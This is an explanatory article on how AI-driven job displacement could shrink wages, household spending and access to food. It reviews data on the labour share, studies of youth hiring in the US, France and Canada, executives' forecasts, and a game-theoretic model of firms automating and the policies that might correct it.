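# How AI-driven job loss could weaken the wage-and-money economy and people's access to food and basic needs

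## How wages and money give people access to food

Most adults in industrial countries grow none of their own food. They work for an employer and use their wages to buy groceries that other people produced. They get housing, heating and medicine in much the same way. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing range of tasks that firms used to pay people to do. This has revived an old question about what happens to households, and to the businesses that sell to them, if AI takes over paid work faster than people find other income. Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine or AI system now does the task. Reabsorption is the return of displaced workers to paid work, including work in tasks that did not exist before. People could lose access to food if displacement outpaces reabsorption for so long that savings and public support run out.

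### From payroll to shop and back

A parcel company pays its drivers, who spend part of their wages at a supermarket. The supermarket uses its takings to pay cashiers, wholesalers, a landlord and shareholders. The cashiers spend their wages too, partly on parcel deliveries. Each payment is one party's spending and another's income, so next month's wages depend on this month's sales, which depend heavily on wages already paid.

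Wages are not the only money going round. Aggregate demand is total spending on goods and services by households, firms, government and foreigners. Economists usually write it as

Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is household consumption, I is investment by firms (including new housing), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Y is then both the country's output and the income that people earn by producing it. In the third quarter of 2026 the US total ran at roughly $33 trillion a year, going by EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), which puts corporate earnings at $4.42 trillion. After inflation, output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment, consumer spending and government spending all rose, and exports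 fell.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital and land. The first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.9% for US businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) noted that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

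The decline that led to these record lows began well before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business measure was 66.2% at the end of 1960. According to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, says the labour share began to fall in 2001 from its post-war range of 60% to 65%. Hours worked outside farming rose 0.2% over the year to mid-2026, so the latest drop did not come from people working less. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the business sector, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a 1.4% rise in unit labour cost and a 4.7% rise in price, so a smaller part of each sale went to workers. Payments to everyone other than workers rose 8.6% per unit of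 output.

How much this affects sales depends on how much of the money recipients spend. The propensity to consume is the share of any extra income that a household spends rather than saves. US households saved 4.1% of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), so they paid out nearly 96 cents of the average dollar. They may treat an extra dollar differently. After-tax income rose by $200.5 billion that month and consumer spending by only $63.8 billion, but one month is a poor guide, since spending had grown twice as fast as income in September.

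Differences between households are more informative. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), which covers 2025. The last column shows spending divided by income.

| Households by income | Income before tax | Spending | Spending per $1 of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $18,125 | $37,935 | $2.09 |
| Second fifth | $46,080 | $51,405 | $1.12 |
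| Middle fifth | $78,584 | $68,983 | $0.88 |
| Fourth fifth | $126,349 | $92,250 | $0.73 |
| Richest fifth | $286,188 | $159,512 | $0.56 |

The poorest fifth can spend twice its income partly because it includes pensioners living on savings, students, and people between jobs. The richest fifth pays more tax, so the table exaggerates how much it saves. Even so, a dollar that moves from a cashier to a shareholder is probably less likely to be spent in a shop soon. It may pay for a data centre instead, which also adds to aggregate demand. The richest fifth already accounts for about 39% of household spending, and the poorest two fifths together for about 22%.

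### What a wage buys

Purchasing power is what a household can buy with its income, savings and credit at current prices. It can fall even without job loss if prices rise faster than pay. US consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Hourly pay adjusted for prices fell 0.1% over the year to mid-2026.

The same loss of purchasing power threatens poor households' access to food far more than rich households'. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel observed that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food. This pattern, now known as Engel's law, still holds. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026), the poorest fifth of US households spent $5,498 on food in 2024, or 33.0% of their pre-tax income. The middle fifth spent $9,097 (12.2%) and the richest fifth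 $16,989 (6.4%). Over an earlier period of two and a half decades, the poorest fifth's share ranged from 28.8% to 42.6%, which the agency attributes to unstable incomes and changing grocery prices.

The same pattern holds across countries. Food eaten at home accounts for less than 10% of household spending in the United States and the United Kingdom, but nearly 60% in Nigeria. Nigeria also has fewer calories available per person, at 2,470 a day compared with 3,902 in the United States. A Nigerian family that loses a third of its income can't protect its meals by cutting other spending, because it has too little other spending to cut.

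The average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, or about $6,825 a month. If a household with that budget lives on one salary and loses it, it has to cover those monthly expenses from other sources or spend less.

| Monthly item | Amount | What the household can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | $1,469 | Almost nothing before the lease ends or the home sells |
| Utilities and phone | $411 | A little |
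| Health insurance | $359 | Little; the bill may rise without an employer's contribution |
| Car insurance, repairs, loan interest | $397 | Little while it keeps the car |
| Petrol | $209 | Some, with no commute |
| Groceries | $541 | Cut at the next shopping trip |
| Restaurants and takeaways | $345 | Stop today |
| Pensions and personal insurance | $848 | Mostly ends with the payroll |
| Everything else | $2,247 | Postpone most of it |

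Say the household stops eating out, stops paying into a pension and postpones everything in the last row. It still needs $3,386 a month, and groceries are the only large item left that it can shrink within a week. (A family with a mortgage needs more, since these figures exclude repayments of principal.) How long it lasts is a matter of division:

weeks = 4.33 × savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

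A household with $5,000 in the bank and no income would run out of money in 6.4 weeks. Halving its grocery bill would extend that to 7.0 weeks, only about four days more, because rent and other bills continue. If a partner's part-time job or an unemployment benefit brought in $2,000 a month, the same savings would last 15.6 weeks, and halving the groceries would add nearly four more. Cutting food therefore helps most when a household still has some income. The $5,000 and $2,000 are only illustrations, but the order in which households cut back doesn't depend on them. They give up small luxuries first, then reduce the quality and quantity of their food, and later miss rent or loan payments.

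Poorer households have less food spending to cut. The poorest fifth of households spent an average of $3,843 on groceries in 2024, or about $74 a week for the whole household, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025).

### Falling spending, lost access and shrinking supply

Warnings that AI will "collapse the economy" and leave people hungry tend to run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

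- Total spending falls: households, firms, government and foreigners together buy less than before.
- People without income cannot buy food that exists: the shelves are full and some households cannot pay.
- The supply of food itself shrinks: farms, processors, hauliers and shops produce or deliver less.

Total spending can fall without anyone eating less, because firms can cancel orders for machinery and families can delay buying a car while everyone keeps buying food. A middle-income household that spends 12% of its income on food can lose much of that income before it has to cut back on food, if it can cut some of its other bills. Transfers, meaning payments or goods that people receive by right without working in exchange, such as unemployment benefit or food aid, can also keep food purchases steady through a deep slump. Whether a recession causes hunger depends on who loses income, how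 much they had saved, and what transfers they can claim.

People can lose access to food even while total spending grows. The poorest fifth of US households spends about $150 billion a year on food ($5,498 times some 27 million households), which is less than half of one percent of a $33 trillion economy. If all of that spending stopped, strong investment growth in a single quarter could fully offset the loss in total output. Output growth of 4.3% therefore doesn't show that everyone can afford to eat. The economist Amartya Sen based a theory of famine on this gap between the food that exists and the food that people can legally obtain.

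Farms can keep producing most of their food even if some households can no longer afford to buy it. American consumers, businesses and public bodies spent $2.51 trillion on food in 2025, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, and $150 billion is about 6% of that. Sellers who lost those customers could lower prices, export more or cut production slightly, and farmers would still sell most of what they grow. Supply would shrink seriously only if producers themselves were hit, for example by a much broader loss of customers or a failure of credit, fuel or transport. Transport and the other steps after the farm deserve as much attention as the harvest, because a country could have plenty of harvested food and still fail to get meals to its cities. Of a typical dollar that Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024, crop and livestock production accounted for 5.8 cents, processing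 for 16.1 cents, wholesalers and retailers for 20.1 cents, and restaurants and other food services for 38.6 cents.

Falling spending, lost access to food and shrinking supply can cause one another. A slump destroys jobs, and some people lose access to food as a result. A shortage raises prices until even people with jobs struggle to buy enough. But each step happens only under certain conditions, which an analyst has to show are present. The three problems would also appear in different data. Falling spending would appear in the national accounts. Lost access would appear in surveys of food insecurity while shops stayed well stocked. A household is food insecure when it lacks reliable access to enough food because it is short of money or other resources. Shrinking supply would appear in data on harvests, factory output and deliveries.

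### An old worry, and what would make it come true

The English economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited every class, but he changed his mind in 1821. In a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagined a capitalist who takes half his men off producing food and other necessities for a year to build a machine. The capitalist's profit stays the same, but his fund for employing labour the next year drops from £13,000 to £5,500, and some of the men lose their work. The workers suffer because the economy produces fewer of the goods that wages buy, so the example is closer to a fall in supply than a fall in demand. Ricardo also thought that higher profits could, in time, finance new hiring. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment"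 for job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards to rise four- to eightfold within a century. For most of the time since, the optimistic parts of both arguments have held up. Machines eliminated particular jobs, new work appeared, and for decades after the Second World War pay made up a fairly steady share of a growing total income.

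For total pay to shrink, the labour share would first have to start falling faster than output grows, because total pay equals the labour share multiplied by output. If the US labour share fell from 52.9% to 40%, output would have to grow by about 32% to keep total pay the same. That would take around eleven years at 2.5% a year, the growth rate of business output outside farming in the year to mid-2026. If the labour share fell that far in three years instead, total pay would drop by about 19%. The loss would be uneven, since some workers would keep their full salaries and others would earn nothing.

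Displaced workers' movement into new jobs would also have to fail in a way it has not failed before. Earlier machines took over some tasks but left people able to move into others. AI would need to take up new tasks about as fast as firms invent them, or do them so cheaply that people's wages for the same work no longer cover rent and food. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, July 2026) leaves open whether the gains would spread or would widen the gaps in income and wealth.

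Money that no longer went to workers would still belong to somebody. It would return to households if its owners hired people, or if governments taxed it and paid it out as transfers. Large-scale hunger would occur only if both hiring and transfers fell short for households whose savings run out in weeks.

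## How many jobs AI has displaced so far, and how quickly people find new work

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, which the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, and there was roughly one job opening per unemployed person. The share of people of prime working age who had a job was close to its highest in decades, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). The share of income going to workers fell to a record low, but hours worked rose as it fell, so the decline is not evidence of job loss. Canada's job market looks weaker. Unemployment there climbed to 6.7% in October 2026, and a growing share of jobseekers had been looking for a long time, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Canada's unemployment rate climbs to 6.7% as hiring stalls in October* (2026).

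None of these figures measures how many jobs AI has displaced, which would be hard to count directly. Firms that blame AI for layoffs may have other reasons, and Gizmodo notes that critics have accused some of using AI as a scapegoat. Vacancies that firms never advertise leave no record. Economists therefore compare occupations whose tasks AI can do ("exposed" occupations) with those whose tasks it mostly can't.

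### Fewer young people hired, few visible layoffs

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment rose about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

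Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Almost all of the gap among young workers came from hiring. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, became rarer for young workers in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

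People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. By a rough estimate, their 21-point shortfall equals at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), even if AI caused all of it.

AI may not be why young workers' employment has lagged in the occupations most exposed to it. Without adjustments, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points. Adjusting also for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Education could explain the gap instead of AI, or AI could be affecting graduates' occupations more because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that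 colleges teach. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

However, the gap has kept widening since July 2025, when it was 15%, long after interest rates peaked. It is also largest in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The three economists say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

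French records show a similar pattern. In October 2026 the Banque de France, the country's central bank, published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues of permanent contracts between January 2019 and March 2026. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by having a language model rate how well AI could do its tasks. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, and the gap was smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). That comes to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, as Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports. A firm can hire less without shrinking when fewer people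 leave, so the drop in hiring doesn't mean that 75,000 jobs were lost. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Statistics Canada's economists found "no broad evidence" in labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least.

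| Country and age group | Measure | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, six months to November 2022 against six months to August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, points to US tariffs, swings in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers then. The Bank of Canada instead measured how easily unemployed people find work. It found that job-finding rates had dropped for workers in highly exposed occupations relative to others, while separation rates stayed about equal. That is closer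 to the US and French results, though the Bank's comparison starts in 2019, before ChatGPT. An Irish government report that Gizmodo describes also found the change mainly in hiring.

Programming is the clearest case. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in the field has fallen over two years in both France and the United States, even as the value of its output has risen, and that young people entering the field seem to have borne most of the decline.

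### Lost tasks, new tasks and the speed of each

A headcount shows only the net result of jobs lost and jobs gained. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separated the two in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Suppose an insurer starts using AI to write customer letters. It needs fewer clerks, which is displacement. If lower costs let it cut prices and sell more policies, it may hire more claims adjusters, which the economists call the productivity effect. It may also create new kinds of work, such as checking the AI's letters for errors, which the paper calls reinstatement. Reinstatement is one way displaced workers can find new jobs.

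In the simplest version of their model, the tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, machines do every task up to I, and each task receives an equal share of spending. Then

labour share = N − I

Labour's share of income falls when automation takes over workers' tasks faster than new tasks are created for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced US demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the reduction grew to about 0.70% a year and the increase fell to about 0.35%, so the balance had shifted against workers well before generative AI. The French Treasury concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

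For a household that depends on wages, the speed of these changes matters more than the final number of jobs. A simple approximation shows why:

people out of work because of AI ≈ workers displaced per month × average months until a new job

Suppose AI displaces 12 million US workers over ten years, or 100,000 a month, and each takes five months to find new work. About 500,000 of them would be out of work at any one time, roughly 0.3% of a labour force of 170 million. If AI displaced 12 million in two years instead, and competition for jobs doubled the search to ten months, the number out of work at once would approach 5 million, or 2.9%. A household with six weeks of savings would run out before its displaced worker found a job in either case, but in the second, about ten times as many of these households would be competing for help and for jobs. This arithmetic leaves out the effect of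 layoffs on other firms' sales.

Slower hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. When as many people enter unemployment as leave it,

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. With s at 1.2% and f at 27%, unemployment is about 4.3%. If f drops to 18% and s doesn't change, unemployment rises to 6.25%. A count of layoffs would show nothing unusual.

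### What people earn after losing a job

Finding a new job often doesn't restore the old income. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania's administrative records to compare workers who left firms that were shedding much of their workforce with similar workers who stayed employed. The displaced workers had been with the same employer for at least six years. Their earnings started to slip before they left, dropped sharply when they left, and years later were still about 25% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their income replacement rate, the share of lost wages recovered through new work or transfers, eventually reached about 75% from new work alone.

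Later research found that displaced workers' earnings losses depend heavily on the state of the job market. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) estimated that US men displaced in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues (2023) compared seven European countries and found that losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because displaced workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job.

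Job loss reduces earnings more where technology has changed the work. J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023) attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New openings in their old occupations required skills they lacked, so many workers moved to lower-paying occupations that used their existing skills.

Few of these findings apply directly to a 23-year-old who never got a first job. The closest comparison may be graduating in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who did so initially earned about 9% less, but the gap halved within five years and faded within ten. Their recovery depended on the economy improving and employers hiring again, which might not happen if AI had permanently taken over entry-level tasks.

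Young people have also adapted to permanent automation. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) found that later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. The pattern with AI has so far been nearly the reverse, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and newcomers struggling to get hired.

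### Forecasts of job loss and how to test them

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now". The letter states that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, organised the letter. It is about the next decade, so it is consistent with his finding of no widespread displacement so far.

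Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In May 2026 he softened this forecast, arguing that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and that part would expand. This is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

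Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect from AI on the US labour market so far. He wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. He also pointed out that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task.

| Forecast | Period | What would count against it |
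|---|---|---|
| Open letter: large-scale displacement is a risk | To about 2036 | Little in the near term, because it gives no number |
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | To May 2030 | Unemployment still below 10% in mid-2030 |
| McCrory: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | To July 2027 | Unemployment rising faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere |

The fastest version of Amodei's forecast, mass unemployment within a year, did not come true, but the slower version still could. For US unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million from its June 2026 level, or more than 200,000 a month after subtracting those who find work.

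McCrory's comparison could miss some of the harm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. US surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any exposed occupation. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed. So McCrory's finding and the gap among young workers can both be accurate.

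Hiring and job-finding rates, broken down by age, education and occupation, would show which forecast is right sooner than the overall unemployment rate would. If McCrory is right, the employment gap among young workers should stop growing, or turn out to reflect education and pandemic-era hiring. If Amodei is right, the gap should spread to older workers, and experienced people who lose exposed jobs should take longer to find new ones. There is a faint sign of that spread among workers aged 26 to 30, whose employment in the second most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 6 points behind the least exposed fifth by June 2026. But once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, that estimate's margin of error also includes zero.

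The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, and that firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Firms can make small cuts by not replacing people who leave. Larger or faster cuts would probably require layoffs, which are more likely in a recession.

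## Why one firm's layoffs reduce every firm's sales

When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps everything it saves on wages. The worker then has less to spend, and other firms lose most of the sales because most of the worker's money went to them. This loss to other firms is called a demand externality. An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it.

Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026, later revised) models whether firms would stop automating if they all understood that they were laying off each other's customers. It concludes that they would continue. The model also shows how large the effect is and when it disappears. The writer John Ganz, in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), saw in this result Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms to do what they must to survive, even when it undermines the economy they all depend on.

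### Seven firms that share their customers

The model has N identical firms in one industry. For each task, a firm can pay a worker the wage w or pay a lower cost c for AI, so automating the task saves s = w − c. Each firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. It automates the easiest tasks first, and later ones are harder to hand over, so it also pays an integration cost that averages kα²/2 over all its tasks, where k measures the difficulty of integration.

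Lost sales depend on two more numbers. Workers spend a share λ of their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover a share η of their lost wages from new jobs or transfers (the income replacement rate). Automating one task therefore takes this much out of the industry's sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms split total sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. Compared with no automation anywhere, its profit changes by

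change in profit per task = sα − kα²/2 − ℓᾱ

where ᾱ is the average share of tasks automated across all the firms. If the firm automates slightly more, it saves s on each extra task, pays kα more in integration costs and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops when the gain and the costs balance, at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

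α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It grows with the number of firms, because each one bears a smaller part of the loss. A monopolist would bear all of it, so the gap would be zero.

Suppose seven firms pay a wage of 1 per task, AI costs 0.3 per task, and k is 1. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost wages. Each automated task then saves a firm s = 0.7 and reduces spending in the industry by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, of which the firm bears one-seventh, or 0.05. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, though all seven would profit most if each automated 35%. Compared with no automation, profit per task rises by 0.016 at 65% and would rise by 0.061 at 35%. Workers' total income, including recovered wages, falls by 45.5% at 65% and would fall by 24.5% at 35%.

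The firms still gain slightly from AI here, so their owners would see nothing alarming in the accounts. The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover, as the table shows for the same seven firms.

| Lost wages recovered (η) | Tasks each firm automates | Jointly best share | Change in profit per task | Best possible change | Workers' income, % of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
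| 0% | 63% | 20% | −0.072 | +0.020 | 37% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% | +0.016 | +0.061 | 55% |
| 60% | 67% | 50% | +0.110 | +0.125 | 73% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | +0.245 | +0.245 | 100% |

If displaced workers recover nothing, every firm ends up poorer than if AI had never arrived. If they recover everything, the externality is gone. The displaced Pennsylvania workers in Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's study eventually reached about 75%, but recovered less at first. An economy could therefore pass through the top rows of the table on its way to the lower ones. (If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 100% and firms would automate too little, since their rivals would get most of the extra sales.)

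### When holding back never pays

Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the case without friction (k = 0), in which a firm automates every task if s is larger than ℓ/N and none if s is smaller. For example, if two firms pay a wage of 1 per task and can buy AI for 0.6, automating a task saves 0.4. If workers spend 80% of their income in the industry and those laid off recover a quarter of their lost wages, automating the task also reduces the industry's sales by 0.6, or 0.3 for each firm. The table gives the first firm's change in profit per task.

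| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.3 |
| Firm automates | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Each firm earns 0.1 more by automating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and each loses 0.2, though neither would have lost anything if both had kept their workers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A promise not to automate wouldn't help, because each firm would still gain by breaking it.

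The dilemma arises when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people, because the firms' combined lost sales must exceed the saving from automating. With the spending and replacement rates in the seven-firm case, AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage. If AI becomes cheap enough, the saving exceeds the lost sales, and automating benefits the firms as a group too.

Workers don't benefit when the gap between what competing firms and a cartel would automate closes. If friction in the seven-firm case fell from 1 to 0.3, each firm would automate everything, and so would a cartel of all seven. There would be no gap, yet workers' income would have fallen by 70%. The gap measures the profit firms lose by failing to coordinate, so it is a poor guide to how many households can't pay for food.

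Falk and Tsoukalas therefore also consider a planner who cares about workers' income as well as profit. With the original friction of 1, a planner who gave one third of the weight to workers' income and two thirds to profit would allow no automation. This extreme result arises partly because the planner counts money income and ignores any benefit to buyers from lower prices.

### Why basic income "fails"

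Falk and Tsoukalas test whether each of six policies would close the gap. In the seven-firm case, the gap is 30 percentage points, and the policies would change it as follows.

| Policy | How it works on the firm | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that raises η to 60% | Each layoff removes less spending | 17 points |
| Universal basic income | Sales rise by the same amount whatever firms do | 30 points |
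| Tax on profits | Every choice becomes less profitable in the same proportion | 30 points |
| Workers receive all profits | Some of the savings return as sales | 26 points |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | Members count each other's losses | 15 points for members |
| Tax on each automated task | Automating costs more | None |

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with or without a job. Workers get the same payment before and after a layoff, so the layoff reduces their spending by as much as it would without the basic income, and the firm has just as much reason to go ahead. A profit tax also leaves the firm's choice unchanged, because if the government takes 30% of profit, the plan that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it.

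Profit-sharing does a little better because workers spend some of what they receive, but no firm would start it alone. If an industry has seven firms and workers spend half their income on its products, a firm that gave away a dollar of profit would get back about seven cents in sales. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff leaves out rival firms, which bear much of the damage. Firms could bargain with each other, but they can't easily check how much their rivals have automated, and each would profit from cheating.

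Basic income fails only to change firms' incentives. It still raises the income of someone who has lost a job, which matters more for access to food than the gap does. Falk and Tsoukalas caution against reading the result as a verdict on every form of basic income. They also find that basic income could raise sales and so attract more firms into the industry. Each firm would then bear a smaller share of the losses it causes, but going from seven firms to fourteen would widen the gap only from 30 to 32.5 points.

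The basic income advocate Scott Santens raises a stronger objection in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job. If so, basic income would also raise η, which does narrow the gap. This is plausible, but it depends on how people behave, which can't be derived from the algebra. Some people might instead take longer to go back to work, a risk that Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge for generous payments to displaced workers.

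Wage insurance (which tops up pay in a worse job) and severance pay raise η directly, because only people who lose work receive them. They would remove the externality if they restored all the lost wages. The model doesn't specify who would pay. Firms couldn't replace the full wage from their savings, because each automated task saves them 0.70 before integration costs and the lost wage is 1.00. Most of the replacement income would have to come from new jobs or other taxpayers.

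### Charging firms for the lost sales

The sixth policy is a Pigouvian tax, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed as a way to make people pay for the harm they do to others. A firm already bears ℓ/N of the sales it destroys, so the tax per automated task should equal the rest:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the seven-firm case, the tax is 0.30, which doubles the cost of AI from 0.3 to 0.6. Each firm then automates 35% of its tasks. If the government returns the revenue to firms in equal shares, each firm gets the full profit gain of 0.061 per task. If the government keeps the revenue, firms are 0.044 per task worse off than they would be without AI, so they would have good reason to oppose the tax.

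The government could also pay the tax revenue to displaced workers. This raises η, so each layoff does less damage and the tax can be lower. Solving for the tax and the replacement rate together in the seven-firm case gives 0.21 and 51%. Firms automate 45.5% of tasks, and workers' income falls by 22% instead of 45.5%. Firms gain 0.008 per task, compared with 0.016 without the tax.

The tax would be hard to collect, because the authorities would have to know which tasks a firm has automated. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests taxing firms' use of AI instead, since a general corporate income tax would also hit profits unrelated to AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several such proposals. Mark Cuban, an investor, suggested a charge on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure usage. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed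 a 10% surcharge on token fees, to be reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei has floated a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

These rates are far below the 100% in the worked case, though that case is invented and doesn't show what the right rate is. Percentage surcharges also become less effective as AI gets cheaper. If the price of AI fell by nine tenths, the amount added by a 10% surcharge would fall by nine tenths too, while each displaced worker's lost spending would stay the same. A token charge also falls on AI that helps people do their jobs. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objects that such taxes would mainly make foreign AI models more attractive. Falk and Tsoukalas see a similar danger in a tax that only one country adopts, and suggest international coordination or charges at the border.

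### What the result depends on

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profit in the industry. That is too pessimistic, since even the richest fifth of US households spend over half their pre-tax income, though much of it goes to other industries. Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to let owners spend some of their profit in the industry. If owners in the seven-firm case spent half of it there, the gap would narrow only from 30 to 26 points, but their spending would make up for all the lost sales except those due to integration costs. Workers' income would still fall by 43%, so many households could lose the means to buy even while sales held up reasonably well.

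The model has only one industry, so it understates firms' incentive to lay off workers but may overstate the total loss of sales. In reality, the clerks a law firm lays off rarely bought legal advice, so the firm loses almost none of its own sales and has even less reason to avoid layoffs than one of seven firms sharing customers. Layoffs also spread losses to other industries. But those industries may hire the displaced workers, and the money spent on AI, which the model treats as lost, is income for someone else.

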